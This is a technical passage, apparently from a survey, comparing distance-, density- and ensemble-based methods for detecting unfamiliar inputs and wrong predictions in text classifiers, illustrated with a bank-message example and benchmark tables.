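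Podolskiy and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in text. Fine-tuning had grouped the 150 intents into tight clusters with centres almost at right angles to one another, so familiar requests took up only about 150 directions. Unfamiliar requests stood out in the remaining directions, where familiar requests hardly varied. Li and colleagues show that no fixed choice of directions works for every set of unfamiliar inputs. With examples of the unfamiliar images, they could select directions that raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions selected for one set of unfamiliar images made detection of other sets worse.

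### Gaussian mixtures and robust estimates

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance S_c and adds up the classes instead of taking the nearest. With π_c as the share of training examples in class c, the density and the score are

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c)
u(z) = −log q(z)

where N(z; μ, S) is the Gaussian density. The score is 1.71 for P, 1.64 for Q and 19.71 for U. Q counts as slightly more familiar than P because it lies between two overlapping classes.

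The density doesn't measure ambiguity, so DDU uses the softmax entropy for that. A low density is a reason to distrust the answer. Otherwise, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues also argue against computing class probabilities from the Gaussians, because the parameters that best fit the embeddings generally don't give the best-calibrated probabilities. By default, *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, doesn't combine DDU's two scores and uses only the softmax entropy for selective prediction. A developer who relied on that default could release an answer even when the density is low.

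Atypical training data can distort any of these estimates. Suppose a tenth of the training messages in each class were pasted texts with z₂ = 3. The centres would move to z₂ = 0.3, the variance along z₂ would rise from 0.25 to 1.035, and the recipe's squared distance would fall from 36 to 7.0, below the cutoff. Robust density estimation, which Yoo and colleagues proposed in 2022 for detecting manipulated texts, limits such effects. It first compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear way of finding the main directions of variation. Then, for each class, it looks for the subset H of a given size, at least about half the examples, whose covariance has the smallest determinant:

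H* = argmin_H det(S_H)

The determinant measures the volume that the points spread over, so the search selects a compact core of texts and leaves out the outliers. A new text's score is its negative log-density under the Gaussian fitted to that core.

### Neighbours and isolation trees

Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that embeddings follow a bell curve. The simplest is d_k(z), the distance from the new embedding z to its k-th nearest training embedding. A bank could use k = 10, for example, and withhold messages whose tenth-nearest neighbour is unusually far away.

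The same distance can be normal in a loose cluster and strange in a tight one. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The reachability distance from z to a neighbour y is the larger of their distance and y's own k-th neighbour distance:

reach(z, y) = max(d_k(y), ‖z − y‖)

The local density ρ(z) is one divided by the average of reach(z, y) over the k neighbours, and

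LOF(z) = average over neighbours y of ρ(y) / ρ(z)

Familiar texts get local outlier factors near 1. If the average reachability distance is 1.5 for a recipe and 0.1 for each of its neighbours, the recipe's factor is 1.5 / 0.1 = 15.

Isolation forest (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) doesn't measure distance at all. Each tree takes a random sample of n training embeddings, usually 256, and splits it repeatedly at a random value of a random coordinate. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. If h(z) is the number of splits, averaged over the trees, the score is

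s(z) = 2^(−h(z) / c(n))

where c(n) is the expected number for random data, about 10.2 for n = 256. An average of 10.2 splits gives 0.5, and an average of 4 gives 0.76. A path usually has at most eight splits, so with 768 coordinates any particular coordinate appears on about 1 percent of paths. The method can therefore easily miss a text that is unusual in only a few coordinates.

The table compares storage and computation for 15,000 training texts, 150 classes and 768 dimensions.

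| Score | Numbers stored | Work per new text |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.7 million (centres and one matrix) | 0.7 million multiplications |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 1.3 million | 1.3 million multiplications |
| One Gaussian per class (DDU) | 89 million | 89 million multiplications |
| Robust density estimation | reference embeddings and a small matrix per class | grows with the number of reference embeddings |
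| Nearest neighbours, LOF | 11.5 million (all embeddings) | 11.5 million multiplications for an exact search |
| Isolation forest, 100 trees | up to 51,100 tree nodes | about 800 comparisons |

The layers of BERT's base version have about 85 million weights and use nearly all of them for every token, so a 20-token message takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. Even the score that takes the most computation adds only about 5 percent to that. For most banks, the number of training examples each method needs will matter more than the added computation.

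### Adding the neighbours' labels

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, combine the distance to the neighbours with their labels. If the nearest training texts mostly have a different label from the predicted one, the prediction is doubtful even in a dense region. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies all the logits by

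W = (α/K) Σ_k exp(−d_k / τ) + λ (S/K + b)

Here K is the number of neighbours (32 in most experiments), d_k is the distance to the k-th one, and S now counts the neighbours that share the predicted label. The constants α, τ, λ and b come from labelled validation data. This amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature, 1/W, for each text, so the predicted label stays the same.

The paper's illustration uses the constants α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1. If 88 percent of the neighbours agree with the label, and they are practically at distance 0 for P and 1.5 away for the recipe, then W is 0.99 for P and 0.60 for the recipe. The recipe's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.77, so a gate that withholds everything with less than 0.8 confidence would withhold it. But when all the neighbours agree, W never falls below 0.55, however distant the text is, so a model that gave the recipe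 log-odds of 8 would still be 99 percent confident.

Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier on MNLI and also tested it on SNLI. On SNLI, the expected calibration error was 9.8 percent for plain softmax, 3.9 percent with temperature scaling and 1.8 percent with kNN-UE. They also measured how far the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeded that of a perfect ranking. On MNLI, this excess fell from 31.3 to 30.2 with the distance term and to 23.8 once they added the neighbors' labels, so most of the gain for a gate that rejects uncertain predictions came from the labels. Scoring the test set took 9.1 seconds with kNN-UE, 8.4 with softmax and 158 with MC dropout.

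The method was weaker as a detector of unfamiliar texts. With film reviews as the familiar data and restaurant reviews as the unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for softmax. A low AUROC here matters little when the score is used as a gate, because sentiment classifiers often work on both kinds of review.

### Keeping unfamiliar texts at a distance

All these scores fail if the encoder gives an unfamiliar text the same embedding as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. The classification task doesn't require the bank's encoder to compute z₂. Without z₂, the recipe's embedding would coincide with P, and both would get the same distance and density scores.

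To rule it out, distances between embeddings have to follow distances between inputs. The formal condition, called bi-Lipschitz, is that for some positive constants a and b and all inputs x and x′,

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents different inputs from merging. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from having huge effects.

Residual networks, whose blocks add a correction g(x) to their input, can meet this condition. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c < 1, the triangle inequality shows that the block scales distances by at least a = 1 − c and at most b = 1 + c. Spectral normalization keeps c small by estimating each weight matrix's spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) during training and scaling the matrix down if the norm is too large. The guarantee weakens with depth. For twelve blocks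 with c = 0.5, a is 0.5¹² ≈ 0.00024, so two inputs could still end up about 4,000 times closer together.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines this with a new output layer. The layer passes the embedding through m random cosine waves, φ(z) = √(2/m) · cos(Az + b), where the matrix A and the vector b are random and fixed. For two classes, the variance of the output is

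v(z) = φ(z)ᵀ [I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ(z_i) φ(z_i)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(z)

where i runs over the training texts. Each training text reduces the variance in its own neighbourhood, and far from all of them v stays near its maximum of about 1. The model then moves its probabilities towards equality where v is large. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the result mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Their own method keeps the spectral normalization and replaces the new layer with Gaussians fitted after training.

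Experiments with DDU suggest that its performance depends on the network's structure. On ImageNet, with unusual photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, DDU had an AUROC of 0.63 with a residual network, compared with 0.58 for the mutual information of an ensemble of three such networks. With an older network without residual connections, DDU had an AUROC of 0.52 and the ensemble 0.57.

Transformers have residual connections too, but the corrections they add come partly from attention, which computes weights from the input itself. Suppose a token with value q attends to two tokens with values t and −t, and all the weight matrices are equal to 1. Attention returns

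t · (e^(qt) − e^(−qt)) / (e^(qt) + e^(−qt)) = t · tanh(qt)

Near q = 0, a small change in q changes the output t² times as much. Limiting the weight matrices cannot bound this factor, because t is part of the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2020 that standard attention has no finite upper bound b when inputs are unbounded. Real transformers rescale the inputs to attention, which bounds t, but the resulting b may be far too large to keep c below 1.

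SNGP therefore constrains very little of a transformer. According to Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, it normalizes only the matrix of the second-to-last classification layer. They also normalize this matrix before computing Mahalanobis distance. This normalization may help in practice, but it can't prevent feature collapse. For example, a layer that maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0) puts the recipe exactly on top of P, and normalization leaves the layer unchanged because its spectral norm is already 1.

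The condition also poses a problem specific to language because it refers to distances between input vectors. "I was charged twice" differs from "I was never charged twice" by one word, so an encoder that preserved such distances perfectly would put these two messages close together and a polite paraphrase of the first one far away.

### Does low density mean unfamiliar?

Even a perfect density model can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs, because density depends on the coordinates used (Le Lan and Dinh, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, 2020). In the bank example, z₂ could be replaced by its percentile among ordinary messages. This would lose no information, since each percentile corresponds to exactly one value of z₂. But the percentiles of ordinary messages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density would be the same everywhere along this coordinate. The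 recipe, at a percentile of 0.999999999, would look as ordinary as P.

Li and colleagues add that a detector needs the likelihood ratio between the unfamiliar and the familiar source, which doesn't change with the coordinates. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the exact familiar density makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking by the value itself, which gives the same order as the likelihood ratio, raises the AUROC to 0.92. Similarly, as they moved the covariance matrices of Gaussians fitted to real image embeddings towards the identity matrix, the Gaussians described familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

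Defenders of density scores can reasonably reply that embedding coordinates are not arbitrary. Training tends to place similar texts close together, and the percentile transformation is designed to undo this. Mahalanobis distance is also unaffected by any linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation or a change of units. The results on CLINC150 support this reply, but the score still has to be tested for each encoder and kind of unfamiliar text. For example, when Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, because classifying the training images did not require the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

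### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Mahalanobis distance also works poorly as a gate on the bank's ordinary messages. Its AUROC for detecting wrong labels is about 0.47, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.80 for softmax response. Most errors occur between the two centres, where the distance is small. The messages with large distances are mainly those that are extreme along z₂, which is unrelated to the label, or those far out on their own side, where the label is nearly always right.

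The objection also applies to the messages the score was designed to catch. If nine out of ten texts near U were complaints in heavy dialect, the distance gate would withhold nine correct labels to avoid labelling one recipe. That is worthwhile only if labelling the recipe would do more harm than withholding the nine correct labels, and the score measures neither harm.

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) measured how well each score could be used to choose which predictions to withhold, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For diagnoses from outpatient visits, softmax response got 0.40, robust density estimation 0.17, DDU 0.00 and Mahalanobis distance −0.06. For predicting deaths in hospital, robust density estimation got 0.45, softmax response 0.38 and Mahalanobis distance 0.37. Lack of similar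 training data may have caused more of the errors in the second task, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Withholding unfamiliar texts can still make sense even though their labels may be right. The bank's error rate on ordinary messages is not evidence about the region around U, so withholding the recipe there avoids guessing. This justifies checking distance separately, alongside softmax response. A gate that requires both a squared distance below 9.21 and a softmax uncertainty below 0.2 releases P but withholds Q as ambiguous and U as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that adding the two kinds of score did not consistently improve the detection of unfamiliar images. A combination did better at withholding wrong diagnoses in the outpatient data, where a method that combines robust density estimation with a measure of ambiguity scored 0.47, compared with 0.40 for softmax response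 alone.

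## How the encoder and the kind of unfamiliarity affect detection

Mahalanobis distance detected unsupported requests on CLINC150 with an AUROC of 0.98, but it does little better than chance on some other texts. Because it measures distances between embeddings, it can detect an unfamiliar text only if the encoder preserves what makes that text different from the training texts. Whether the encoder does so depends on its training and on the kind of difference.

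### Background and semantic shifts, near and far

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features φ_s, which vary with the label y, and background features φ_b, which do not:

p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s) and p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b)

A background shift changes the topic, source or style of a text while the labels still apply, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift introduces a new meaning or class, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. In a film review, the word "movie" is a background feature, while "beautifully" is a semantic one. Many real texts shift in both ways, so Arora and colleagues classify them by the larger change.

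In the bank example, z₁ is a semantic feature and z₂ is a background feature, so the head cannot detect a shift along z₂ alone.

"Near" and "far" describe the size of a shift. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) calls a shift near if the unfamiliar texts come from the same domain as the training data but belong to new classes, and far if they come from another domain. For a model trained only on requests for bank transfers, a question about the account balance is near, and a question about the first American in space is far. Other papers define the terms differently. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) count tweets as near to news headlines because the topics are similar, although the styles differ.

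### Which detector suits which shift

Arora and colleagues compared two scores. One was the softmax confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The other was perplexity under GPT-2, an early text-generating model that they fine-tuned on the familiar texts. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens))

so it is high when the tokens are improbable. Perplexity measures the density of the text itself, whereas the scores in the previous section measure the density of embeddings.

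| Training texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp | background | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 points |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 points |
| Five news topics | Other news topics | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | no right label |
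| Four Wikipedia classes | Other classes | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | no right label |

Perplexity detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than softmax did, and softmax was better on both semantic shifts. For a gate, though, the classifier's accuracy on the shifted data, shown in the last column, matters more. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4 percent of the Yelp reviews correctly, so a gate that rejected everything with high perplexity would have withheld mostly correct answers.

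Perplexity can miss unfamiliar text that is repetitive, because language models give such text a high probability. When the unfamiliar texts were MNLI examples with "and true is true" appended five times, its AUROC was 0.196, far worse than chance. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this.

The table shows four of the eight detectors that Baran and colleagues tested on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the logits with the embedding.

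| Training texts | Unfamiliar texts | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 7 topics | Headlines, 10 other topics | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Headlines, 7 topics | Tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| Headlines, 7 topics | IMDB | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Headlines, 7 topics | Other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Headlines, 7 topics | Randomly mixed words from the same topics | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.607 |
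| Computer newsgroups | Politics newsgroups | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.878 | 0.801 |

Nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax on every pair in the benchmark, including the semantic shifts, where softmax had beaten perplexity. These results are compatible because GPT-2's perplexity depends on every word, while the embedding of a fine-tuned classifier emphasizes differences between classes. So the rule that density works better for background shifts and confidence for semantic shifts does not apply to distances between embeddings.

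No detector got above 0.68 on the randomly mixed words, though a person would notice at once that these texts made no sense. Each text had as many words as a headline, drawn from headlines on one of the training topics. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifiers still treat a text much like an unordered bag of words. Word order helps little in sorting headlines by topic, and the embeddings seem to have kept little of it.

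### Text length as a confounder

Detectors may succeed on "far" texts partly because of the texts' length. The headlines in this benchmark average about 10 words, the IMDB reviews 231 and the Yelp reviews 133. SST-2, whose sentences also average about 10 words, was the hardest of the three review collections to tell from headlines. The nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.964 on SST-2, compared with 0.998 on IMDB.

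Arora and colleagues replaced perplexity, which averages over tokens, with the total log-probability of the text. With IMDB as the familiar data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar, the AUROC fell to nearly 0. Each extra token lowers the total, so short SST-2 texts were scored as more probable than long IMDB texts.

Length can also affect embeddings. Suppose an encoder averages its token vectors, and these vary independently with variance v. The average of S tokens then has variance v/S. If the training texts have 231 tokens and a new text has 9.5, the new text's expected squared distance from the centre is about 24 times that of a training text, even if every word is ordinary. If the detector were instead fitted on short texts, a long text would lie unusually close to the centre and be scored as typical. The vectors within a real text are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the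 benchmark results have the same asymmetry. Nearest neighbours reached 0.978 with IMDB as the training data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar data, and only 0.872 the other way round.

A tester can check for this by using word count alone as a detector. If word count does nearly as well as the distance, the distance's performance is only weak evidence that it detects anything beyond word count.

### What fine-tuning keeps and discards

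In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) applied the same distance formulas to a RoBERTa that had only been pretrained and to copies fine-tuned on the familiar texts. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance results for the pretrained model and the copy fine-tuned with ordinary classification training. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar texts.

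| Familiar → unfamiliar | Shift | Pretrained: AUROC | Missed | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE (sentence pairs) | far | 1.000 | 0% | 0.945 | 28.5% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | background | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.893 | 61.8% |
| News topics → other news topics | near | 0.550 | 93.9% | 0.877 | 46.7% |

The angles between embeddings may explain this. In the pretrained model, the centres of the 20 newsgroup topics were 1.5 degrees apart on average, and the posts lay about 4 degrees from their own topic's centre, so all the posts formed a single cluster. Texts from another domain formed a separate one. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data), the topic centres were 91 degrees apart and the posts lay about 20 degrees from their own centre. Unfamiliar texts then tended to fall between the clusters they most resembled.

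For the news topics, the pretrained model put familiar and unfamiliar headlines in the same cluster. Fine-tuning strengthened the features that distinguish topics, and new topics differ in some of those features too. This also explains why fine-tuning helped Podolskiy and colleagues on CLINC150, where the unfamiliar requests are near the familiar ones. Detection still depends on how near they are. On SNIPS, a smaller set of requests, Podolskiy and colleagues report that detection dropped markedly when one of two similar intents (searching for film screenings and searching for creative works) was familiar and the other was not.

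The loss on far and background shifts is an example of feature collapse, which can also happen gradually. In the bank example, suppose fine-tuning replaces z₂ with s·z₂ + e, where e is variation from other sources with a standard deviation of 0.1. If e happens to be zero for the recipe, its squared distance in this direction is

(3s)² / (0.25s² + 0.01)

The recipe's squared distance is 34.6 for s = 1, 7.2 for s = 0.1 and 0.09 for s = 0.01. Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread, so shrinking a direction does no harm until the useful part becomes smaller than the other variation. At s = 0.1, the recipe already falls below the earlier cutoff of 9.21, while the head's accuracy is unchanged.

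More fine-tuning can hurt detection without improving the classifier. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.8 percent after one epoch and 93.9 percent after ten, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, with SST-2 as the out-of-distribution data, fell from 0.951 to 0.893. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. On 20 Newsgroups, though, the extra epochs raised accuracy from 79 to 86 percent, so stopping early would leave the classifier less accurate. Freezing the encoder and training only the head gave even lower accuracy, about 61 percent after 100 epochs. A bank could instead keep the pretrained checkpoint alongside the fine-tuned model and run each message through both, which takes about twice the compute.

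An image experiment also points to collapse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra penalty that pulls each embedding towards its class centre. The penalty improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937. This difference is small, and the experiment used photographs rather than text. Ray also reports a larger advantage over deep ensembles (0.948 against 0.883), but that comparison is unfair because part of the detector had trained on examples from one of the unfamiliar test sets.

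### Why a perfect score on far texts says little about near ones

A far text usually differs from the training texts in vocabulary, style, topic and length, and a detector needs only one of these differences to recognize it. A near text may differ only in what the customer wants. An AUROC of 1.000 doesn't show how easy the test was, because 1.000 is the maximum.

A high average can hide poor detection on one kind of unfamiliar text. Uppaal and colleagues tested a pretrained model with Mahalanobis distance on nine pairs of datasets, and its average AUROC was 0.95. Eight pairs scored at least 0.99, but the ninth, the only one in which the unfamiliar text was similar to the familiar text, scored 0.55. Nearest-neighbour distance did better on that pair, at 0.816, but still missed 84.5 percent of the unfamiliar headlines.

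The far pairs are also less realistic. Arora and colleagues left out texts meant for a different task because users typically know what a system is for. A bank's customers seldom paste in recipes, but they often ask about a product missing from the training data.

### Layers and pooling

The choice of layer involves the same trade-off, since the layers nearest the output are the most specialized for the task. RoBERTa's classification head begins with a dense layer that transforms the embedding again. When Uppaal and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance after this layer instead of before it, the share of missed RTE texts rose from 28.5 to 37.3 percent. For the near news topics, the AUROC hardly changed (0.877 before and 0.887 after). Ray combined an early layer, which represents texture, with a late one that represents image content. Combining layers in a similar way might help with text,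 but this experiment does not test that.

An encoder returns one vector per token, and pooling combines them into a single embedding. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show how averaging the vectors can hide an anomaly. Suppose every familiar text has two token vectors, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

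Their remedy is attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. For a learned direction w and a constant β, token z_s gets the weight

a_s = exp(β wᵀz_s) / Σ_r exp(β wᵀz_r)

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have projections wᵀz of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted projection is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a projection of 0, so their weighted projection is also 0. The score is the squared difference between the weighted projection and the one for the whole training set, summed over many learned directions. If β is 0 and there are as many directions as dimensions, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance on the averages.

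For a model trained to summarize BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance detected CNN and Daily Mail articles, a near shift, with an AUROC of 0.690 using averaging and 0.975 using attention pooling. Attention pooling reduced the share of these unfamiliar articles missed from 92 to 13 percent. For chat dialogues, a far shift, both methods had an AUROC of 0.998, so only the near shift could show the improvement.

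Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between averaging all the tokens and using only the first one, but they compared the two on far shifts, where nearly every score was at its maximum. The choice may still matter for near texts, or for a long message with one odd sentence.

### Cosine distance, norms and dominant directions

Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of text-generating models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the embedding of the last token. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis and cosine distance both had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on far shifts. For near shifts, the researchers split the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 so that half of the intents in each domain were unfamiliar.

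| Near shift | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax | Missed with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 58.7% |
| Banking | 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.823 | 20.0% |
| Travel | 7B | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.584 | 73.8% |
| Travel | 65B | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 7.6% |

The largest model was clearly better on near texts, though it still missed a fifth of the unfamiliar banking requests. Liu and colleagues call cosine distance the best detector, but in this table it is about level with Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage is clearer with very little data. In one fine-tuning test with a single example per class, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.954 and Mahalanobis distance exactly 0.5, probably because each class centre is then the same as its only example, which leaves no spread within a class and makes the covariance matrix zero.

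Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it suits embeddings whose length varies for irrelevant reasons but loses information when length matters. In the bank example, a message at (6, 0) points in the same direction as the centre of the complaints, so its cosine distance from the centre is 0, even though it lies five standard deviations away.

Angles between embeddings are also harder to use when all the embeddings share a large component in one direction. The recipe and the complaint P are 72 degrees apart as seen from the origin. If the encoder added a third coordinate of about 10 to every text, the angle would shrink to 17 degrees, and small irrelevant variations could more easily obscure the difference. Mahalanobis distance avoids this by subtracting the class centre first.

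Embeddings from the BERT family have this property, known as anisotropy: they all lie within a narrow cone. Liu and colleagues say that LLaMA's embeddings are more evenly spread, and that this explains why cosine distance works so well on them. The results of Uppaal and colleagues cast some doubt on that explanation. They scaled RoBERTa's embeddings to length 1 before finding the nearest neighbours, and for unit vectors

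‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so their ranking is the same as a ranking by cosine distance. On the pretrained model, with its narrow cone, this score still had AUROCs of 0.967 to 1.000 on far and background shifts. An even spread may help, but it is evidently not necessary for cosine distance to detect far texts.

### When the answering model is closed

Many companies use a commercial model that returns text but not its embeddings. They can still run each input through a separate encoder and measure its distance from a collection of familiar texts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) does this with a small open encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and adapts detectors from computer vision to its 1,024-dimensional embeddings. Several of these detectors originally required classifier weights or probabilities, which the encoder lacks, so some of the adapted versions take them from an auxiliary classifier. The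 resulting scores describe the encoder and any auxiliary classifier, and do not measure anything about the weights of the model that answers.

The encoder has to be chosen by testing. *TAD-Bench* (2025) tests off-the-shelf embeddings, including OpenAI's, on spam, fake news and offensive language, and cites a 2024 benchmark in which no single method was best on all datasets. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao (2025) found that the table of detection results across models is strongly low-rank, meaning that a few shared patterns account for most of it. A company could therefore test a new encoder on a few datasets and estimate its results on the others. These benchmarks measure whether a text belongs to an unusual category, not whether some other model would answer it wrongly.

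A separate encoder can indicate that a message is in another language, on a new topic or unlike anything in the company's records. It also avoids any collapse caused by fine-tuning the answering model. But "familiar" here means close to the company's reference texts, which may have little in common with the closed model's training data. A commercial model has probably trained on thousands of soup recipes and could answer questions about them well, even if the company's records contain none.

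An input's distance also can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one. If the closed model answers the same message twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, both answers get the same score. The scores also stay the same if the provider replaces the model, even if the error rate doubles. Distance can still help a gate if errors are more common on distant inputs. To find out whether they are, the company has to check a sample of the model's answers at different distances, and check again whenever the model changes.

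## Comparisons on text classification

Few studies test dropout, ensembles and distance scores on the same model and texts to see which best finds a classifier's wrong answers. The most complete comparison is from 2022, and two newer ones, from 2025 and 2026, leave out ensembles.

### Finding errors on familiar texts

In the 2022 comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA, an encoder with 110 million parameters, on four tasks. In MRPC, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing; in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. In CoNLL-2003, it labels each token as part of a name, such as a person's or a place's, or as an ordinary word. The researchers used only a tenth of the training data for SST-2 and CoNLL-2003. Dropout was active in all layers, and each ensemble member trained on a random 90 percent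 of the data.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the area under the risk-coverage curve over six random seeds. Lower is better. The areas are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. For dropout and the ensemble, the uncertainty score is one minus the highest averaged probability.

| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Names, per token | Names, per sentence |
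|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 | 6.1 ± 0.6 | 18.8 ± 3.4 |
| MC dropout | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 15.8 ± 3.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 12.1 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 4.3 | 4.2 ± 1.4 | 13.9 ± 4.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 ± 1.3 | 13.1 ± 2.6 | 41.7 ± 1.5 | 10.3 ± 3.6 | 17.1 ± 5.1 |

On the first three tasks, all three methods did better than softmax response on average. The differences among the three are mostly smaller than the variation between seeds, so these results don't establish a ranking. Mahalanobis distance takes the least compute of the three because it needs only one forward pass.

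The distance's success is surprising, because in the bank example it was slightly worse than chance at finding wrong labels. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. Suppose it pulls each of the bank's classes into a tight cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along z₁ instead of 1. If the ambiguous message Q stays halfway between the centres, it is five standard deviations from each, and its squared distance rises from 1 to 25. In such an embedding, the distance flags both ambiguous and unfamiliar texts.

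The distance did much worse at finding wrong labels for single tokens, where even softmax response beat it, possibly because the class of ordinary words includes almost the entire vocabulary, which a single centre describes badly. Only the ensemble clearly improved on softmax response for this task.

For whole sentences, the distance did better than softmax response but worse than dropout and the ensemble. A sentence counts as wrong if any of its labels is wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues used the largest token score as the sentence score for the distance, but summed the token scores for the other methods. Both the sum and the chance of an error grow with sentence length. If 2 percent of labels were wrong, independently of each other, a 10-token sentence would contain an error 18 percent of the time and a 40-token sentence 55 percent of the time. Sentence length may therefore explain part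 of the lead that dropout and the ensemble have over the distance.

The results also depended on the method of computing the score from the predictions. When the same ensembles used the variance of the members' probabilities instead of their average, the area rose from 13.0 to 20.7 on MRPC, nearly as bad as softmax response, and from 43.7 to 50.2 on CoLA, slightly worse than softmax response. Variance misses ambiguity when all members give similarly uncertain predictions, and such ambiguity evidently accounts for many of the errors on these tasks. With dropout, the two scores gave similar results.

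Part of the advantage over softmax response also came from how the baseline was trained. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried adding a training penalty for cases in which the model is more confident about a wrong answer than about a right one. On MRPC, this lowered the area for softmax response from 22.3 to 14.6 without additional passes. The area for dropout with the variance score fell only from 14.0 to 12.8, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 8.4 to 1.8. On CoLA, however, the penalty raised the area for softmax response from 49.5 to 57.0.

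They also tested a form of dropout that repeats only the last layer and picks masks that keep dissimilar units switched on. Its extra computation is less than 0.5 percent of that added by full dropout. Without the training penalty, it reached areas of 21.8 on MRPC, 17.6 on SST-2 and 47.9 on CoLA, hardly better than softmax response. This agrees with what Holm and colleagues found when they repeated only the final dropout layer.

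### Accuracy with people in the loop

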